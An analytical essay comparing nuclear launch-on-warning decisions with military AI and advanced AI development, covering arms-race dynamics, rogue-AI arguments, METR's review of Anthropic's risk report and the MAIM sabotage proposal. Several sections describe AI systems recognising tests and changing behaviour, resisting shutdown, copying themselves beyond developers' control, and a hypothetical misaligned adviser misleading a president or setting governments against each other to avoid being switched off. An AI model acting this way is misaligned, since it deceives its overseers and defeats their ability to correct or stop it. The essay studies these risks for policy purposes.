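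In past arms races, a country could trail its rival and still defend itself. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has about 16 percent as many nuclear warheads as the United States and still deters it. But policymakers talk about AI as a race in which the loser loses everything, perhaps permanently, so even a small lead can frighten a rival. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans had expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment."

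Arms races also encourage people to misjudge their rivals. In the 1950s many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and neither existed. Before the First World War, planners thought railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, but in the trenches they favored the defender. Singer thinks the common belief that AI rewards whoever strikes first is the same mistake. AI also makes deception easier, and he reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. His main example of speed is the hypersonic glider, which reduces the time to decide mostly for a president who insists on radar confirmation.

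The evidence from 2026 supports Singer on military AI. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship began when an analyst wrongly trusted a chatbot, and no government is known to have given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. His account mainly leaves out automatic retaliation, for which Perimeter is a precedent.

He has less evidence that the fear of machines crowds out other concerns. He shows that funders pay for research on it, but not that they would otherwise have paid for research on arms racing or hypersonic weapons. The US Department of Defense, one of the funders he lists, also pays for much work on ordinary nuclear dangers. Studies of AI in nuclear crises can also shed light on his own concerns, as Payne's war games did by producing evidence about deadlines and misread accidents.

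Singer's argument also covers only some rogue-AI scenarios. He explains why a leader would not hand nuclear weapons to a machine or blindly obey one, but an AI system might be able to escape human control without a leader doing either.

### Five features compared

| | Nuclear launch on warning | Military AI | Building advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | No, once a missile has left | Often, until somebody fires | Usually, while they still control the system |
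| Time to decide | Minutes | Seconds in a cyberattack, hours or days in planning | Usually months or years |
| Uncertain signals | A sensor may report an attack that isn't happening | The same, plus mistaken analysis and faked evidence | A model may behave well in tests and badly later |
| Pressure to go first | Silo missiles may be lost by waiting | High if AI can find hidden forces | Companies and states fear falling behind for good |
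| Who decides | One leader | Commanders, analysts and operators | Many companies and governments |

The launch decision closely resembles military AI on several of these points, but it resembles building advanced AI mainly in the pressure to go first and the possibility of an irreversible mistake.

Developers can retrain a model or switch it off while they control the computers it runs on. They might lose that power if the model copied itself elsewhere, or if people depended on it so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster. A missile launch becomes irreversible at a known moment, but people might not notice when they can no longer retrain an AI system or switch it off.

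Developers usually have more time than a president. A company that needs another month to test a model can take it if it accepts the commercial cost, but a president has no way to get more minutes. The exception would be a very fast "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems doing AI research produce better AI researchers, which speed up the next round. Some people think this could take days or weeks, in which case a company or government might have to make decisions about as quickly as in a nuclear crisis.

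AI developers have worse evidence than early-warning crews, who can check satellites against radar and would know within about half an hour whether a reported attack was real. A mistaken belief that an AI model is safe could last for years, because there is no set time by which the mistake would become clear.

The pressure to go first may also have a different structure. In Schelling's main model, two governments that trusted each other would both wait, because each valued peace most. Supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, see other payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with these scores:

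| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Your side holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Your side races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would get 3 instead of 2 if neither raced. Trust alone would not stop them, because each would still gain by racing against a rival that held back. *Against racing to AGI* rejects this view because a race makes disaster more likely for the winner too. It argues that racing makes sense, if ever, only against an opponent that is certain to race. If that is right, the AI race is closer to Schelling's problem, and reassurance could help end it. An article in Lawfare casts doubt on whether there is a prize at all, arguing that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, leaving a competition with "no finish line."

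The two cases differ most in who decides. A president can start a nuclear war alone but can also prevent one by refusing to launch, at least until the other side fires. No single AI developer can refuse on behalf of the rest. Suppose 12 companies each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerously unsafe system in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because real companies differ in ability and copy one another's practices. Still, persuading one person to hold back is often enough to prevent a launch, while preventing an unsafe AI release may require every leading company to be careful.

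### The case for taking rogue AI seriously

Missiles and faulty sensors have no aims. The 46-cent chip that failed at NORAD in 1980 didn't change its behavior in response to the investigators looking for it. An AI system that pursued its own goals might do so, as Wiener feared when he doubted that complete intelligence and complete obedience go together.

The argument that AI could go rogue starts with training. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and the score often depends partly on people's ratings of its answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent this use of ratings, called it a temporary fix, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Their reason was that a model that produces answers people like may not have the goals those people intended. Some AI agents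 had already acted on systems outside their tests in ways their developers did not intend.

A model with an unintended goal can be dangerous without hating anyone, because more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action are useful for many goals. A capable system might resist being switched off because it could not finish its task otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out this reasoning but adds that not every capable AI will seek power. In its account, an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself only if it were capable and independent, had access to important systems, and faced weak safeguards.

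Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned models can recognize a test and change their behavior. Hinton compared people overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This differs greatly from a nuclear false alarm, where a president who waits for more evidence will usually learn the truth. People who wait while an AI system hides its aims may only give it time to become harder to stop.

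Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen soon. In the lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems "call[ing] the shots" while a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A constant risk of about 21 percent a year would produce that figure, though he expects much of the danger to come later in the period. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down much. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10 percent risk of human extinction was "a not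 unreasonable estimate."

Christiano's 10 percent is about ten times the central estimate of the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war in the 2013 study of false alarms. Both figures involve guesswork, but the nuclear estimate has a firmer basis because its researchers had records of real alarms, while Christiano has no past takeovers to study. His figure is a judgment about where research is heading. Few people are better placed to make that judgment, but it is not the same kind of measurement as the nuclear estimate.

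METR, a research group that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents inside those companies, which it published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or good alignment. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Unpublished examples also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

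This review is compatible with Christiano's warning because METR judged the models of July 2026, while he was talking about models that companies might build over the next three years. If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve unless safeguards improve too.

Sceptics can fairly reply that the argument for a rogue machine has many steps. Evidence that a model games its tests does not establish that it could take over a government, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* insists on separate evidence for each step. The launch decision needs fewer assumptions, because the missiles, the short flight times and the false alarms all exist. Its danger is therefore better established, though not necessarily larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the risks of losing a race and of starting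 a war as familiar from earlier arms races. The new risk is that humanity as a whole loses control, and the paper calls any analysis that ignores this risk "drastically incomplete."

### Where the nuclear case misleads

A nuclear war would begin with an order at a particular moment. AI has no equivalent of that order. A company trains a model, tests it, releases it, connects it to other software and gives it more independence, often over several years. *Against racing to AGI* lists five separate ways this could lead to catastrophe:

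- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A state goes to war to keep its rival from building AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that individually do what they are told.

The launch decision is most relevant to the war. It is of little use for understanding misuse, and it is a poor guide to the slow transfer of power, in which nobody makes a fatal decision and there may be no acute disaster. The paper also stresses that these risks are not "one-shot" and could arise long after the first AGI.

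A slow danger gives people more chances to correct a mistake, but each chance may be less likely to succeed than the last. Suppose people hand authority to AI in ten steps, with a 30 percent chance at each step that they notice a problem and reverse course. The chance that they reverse course at some point is 97 percent. If each step makes them more dependent on AI and halves their chance of turning back, the overall chance falls to 49 percent, most of it from the first three steps. Unlike a president, who has one launch decision and too little time to make it, people handing authority to AI have plenty of time, but the best moment to act comes before the danger is obvious.

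Holding back also means giving up more with AI. A president who ignores a false alarm loses nothing, but a company that delays a useful model loses revenue, and its customers go without the model's benefits, which might include better medical care. Governments own nuclear weapons and have only military uses for them, whereas private companies sell AI to the public. Asking developers to wait for better evidence therefore means asking them to accept these losses, and they will want to know how much the delay would improve safety.

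### Nuclear winter as an alternative

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack proposed a different nuclear comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), arguing that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They were responding to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of leading figures in AI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. Scientists began to take this possibility seriously only in the 1980s, decades after the first nuclear weapons.

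Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack want people to think of AI as a disruption that spreads unpredictably through connected global systems, according to a summary from CISAC, a Stanford research center. They point to harms that have already begun, such as disinformation, political polarization and fake media that make it harder to agree on what is true. They also warn that treating nuclear war as all-or-nothing encouraged some of the most dangerous behavior of the arms race.

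Nuclear winter is a better comparison than a missile launch for harms that build up and spread, including the gradual collapse described in *Against racing to AGI*. It is a worse comparison for a military crisis, where the difficulty is deciding in time. Nuclear winter would also begin suddenly, because the smoke would come from a war. Neither smoke nor a missile has aims, so both comparisons leave out the main worry of people who fear rogue AI.

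The two nuclear comparisons can also describe different stages of one disaster. Fake videos and distrust might build up for years and then make a false warning more believable during a crisis. In Bayesian terms, leaders would already consider an attack more likely before the alarm sounded.

### A misaligned adviser in a crisis

A rogue machine could also influence a human's launch decision. Suppose a president's staff use an AI system with hidden aims to summarize intelligence and draft options. The system has no authority to launch anything. During a crisis, it leaves out the option to wait, overstates the evidence of an attack or describes a rival's offer as a trick. The president has seven minutes to decide, and no human has had time to read the underlying reports.

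In most rogue-AI scenarios, a machine has to evade or overpower many people, but in a launch decision it would have to mislead only one person, who can act without anyone's consent. Concentrating authority in this way makes a launch decision dangerous, and it would also make the AI's task easier. The lack of time would rule out the usual ways of catching the AI.

In a lecture reported by Gibbs, Christiano described a related tactic, in which a system resisting control could play people with conflicting goals off against one another and "create confusion about what is happening." He was talking about a government trying to shut down AI, but a confrontation between two nuclear powers could also help an AI system avoid being shut down, because each government would be reluctant to switch off useful military systems while it expected an attack. An AI system that depended on power stations and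 data centers would have little reason to want an all-out nuclear war, though it might cause one by misjudging how far it could push the two governments.

Ordinary testing would protect less against a misaligned adviser than against a faulty one. If a system with a fixed rate of serious error gets through 1,000 simulated crises without a serious mistake, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in simulations and real crises. A misaligned system that could tell them apart might pass every test. Asking it the same question several times would not help much either, because a system with a plan could give the same answer every time.

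Nobody has found such an adviser, and some of the protection against false alarms would also work against one. Officers might catch a mistake or a lie if they could compare the adviser's summary with satellite and radar data that no AI model had processed. They would have no independent check on the adviser's account of an enemy leader's intentions.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

In a second combination, people attack AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage a rival that is about to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which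 either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons so quickly that it could disarm its nuclear rivals. Other states could not trust a rival's promises of restraint, so they would watch its AI projects and disrupt any that seemed close to success. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centers. Each state would know this, which should discourage it from trying to win the race outright.

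*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the clearest trigger as a project in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Rivals would have reason to fear that the state running it might succeed and dominate them, or might lose control of the result, which would threaten its allies and its own people as well. Fear of a rogue machine would then be one cause of a conflict between governments, even if nobody ever built one.

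Unlike mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, MAIM involves threatening to act before a rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, but an attack on an unfinished project is closer to a preventive strike, like the one von Neumann wanted against the Soviet Union.

The main difficulty, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that a state needs to know how close its rival is to superintelligence in order to decide when to act, and this is hard to observe. It can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter more and is much easier to hide. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. Work on superintelligence would also be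 spread across many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States were building leading models when Arnold wrote.

A state could therefore make either of the mistakes that worried early-warning officers. It might miss a breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary national computing service. Arnold also describes a version of Schelling's spiral, in which each side fears that the other believes it is close to success, and so attacks before the other can.

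The earlier threshold calculation shows why the kind of attack matters. Let *b* be a state's loss if its rival's project succeeds, and *a* its loss from attacking the project, including harm from any retaliation. If the attack is sure to work, the state does better to attack once it thinks the chance of the rival's success exceeds a/b.

| | Rival's success would cost 100 | Rival's success would cost 30 |
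|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, costing 5 | Attack above 5% | Attack above 17% |
| Missile strike, costing 40 | Attack above 40% | Never worth attacking |

A state that launched a cyberattack as soon as it put a project's chance of success above 5 percent would hit projects that were going to fail anyway about 19 times in 20, even if its estimates were accurate. Such mistakes might be tolerable if engineers could repair the damage in a week. In that respect, mild sabotage is more like starting the bombers' engines than launching a missile. But the victim might not know the attack was meant to be mild, and it could retaliate against something more important than a data center.

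Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, the RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that stops its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis objects that a self-improving project might succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get decisively ahead, since American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart.

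Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years to act. They also say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to agree on warning steps, discuss which projects are unacceptable and allow inspections, so that sabotage becomes less likely and more predictable. Even a rival determined to continue would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

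They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without MAIM, but an openly declared policy of sabotage would not necessarily make things calmer. Agreed limits and inspections could reduce false alarms, though a rival might be least willing to accept inspectors when they mattered most. Regular sabotage could also accustom both sides to attacks on each other's computer networks, some of which might support nuclear forces. The proposal looks much safer if inspections come first, backed by the threat of sabotage.

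RAND researchers have suggested lowering the stakes of a rival's success instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country that could withstand a rival's success would have less reason to attack, much as a country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines has less reason to launch on warning. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances between governments. Resilience against a rival state would help much less if the rival lost control of its AI, so this approach deals better with the arms race than with the rogue machine.

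### Which comparison leads to better policy?

In AI Frontiers, Singer advises regulating hypersonic missiles and other weapons that shorten the decision window, making arms races less dangerous by improving defenses, and teaching leaders what AI can really do. He sees little value in symbolic promises to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. This is mostly good advice about nuclear war. But limits on hypersonic missiles would not remove the ordinary submarine missiles that already leave a president about seven minutes to decide. A promise not to automate a launch may also be more valuable than he thinks in a country that fears losing its whole arsenal.

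His recommendations would do almost nothing about an AI system that hid its aims from its developers. To guard against such a system, companies would need better ways to align and test models, limits on what models can access, and a willingness to stop. Those measures would not give a president more time to decide during a false alarm. Neither comparison is enough to guide a government that takes both dangers seriously.

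Some policies would help with both launch decisions and rogue machines. If companies and states felt less pressure to race, they would have more time to test AI before using it in weapons or giving it more independence. Better network security would make it harder for an enemy, or an AI system, to tamper with nuclear communications.

The usual lesson of the Cold War false alarms is to wait for better evidence before doing anything irreversible. But Christiano told Patel that companies and governments probably don't yet assess risk well enough to notice when AI development starts to go wrong, so waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. A sensible compromise is to take reversible steps early, such as pausing a training run, and to demand much stronger evidence before bombing a data center.

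Security is harder to settle. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise China could take the technology and slowing down would add little safety. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects against sabotage so heavily that rivals see it as a bid for dominance. Companies could in principle guard their secrets while leaving their data centers exposed to attack, but many defenses against theft also protect against sabotage, and a rival government might not be able to tell which one a company meant to prevent.
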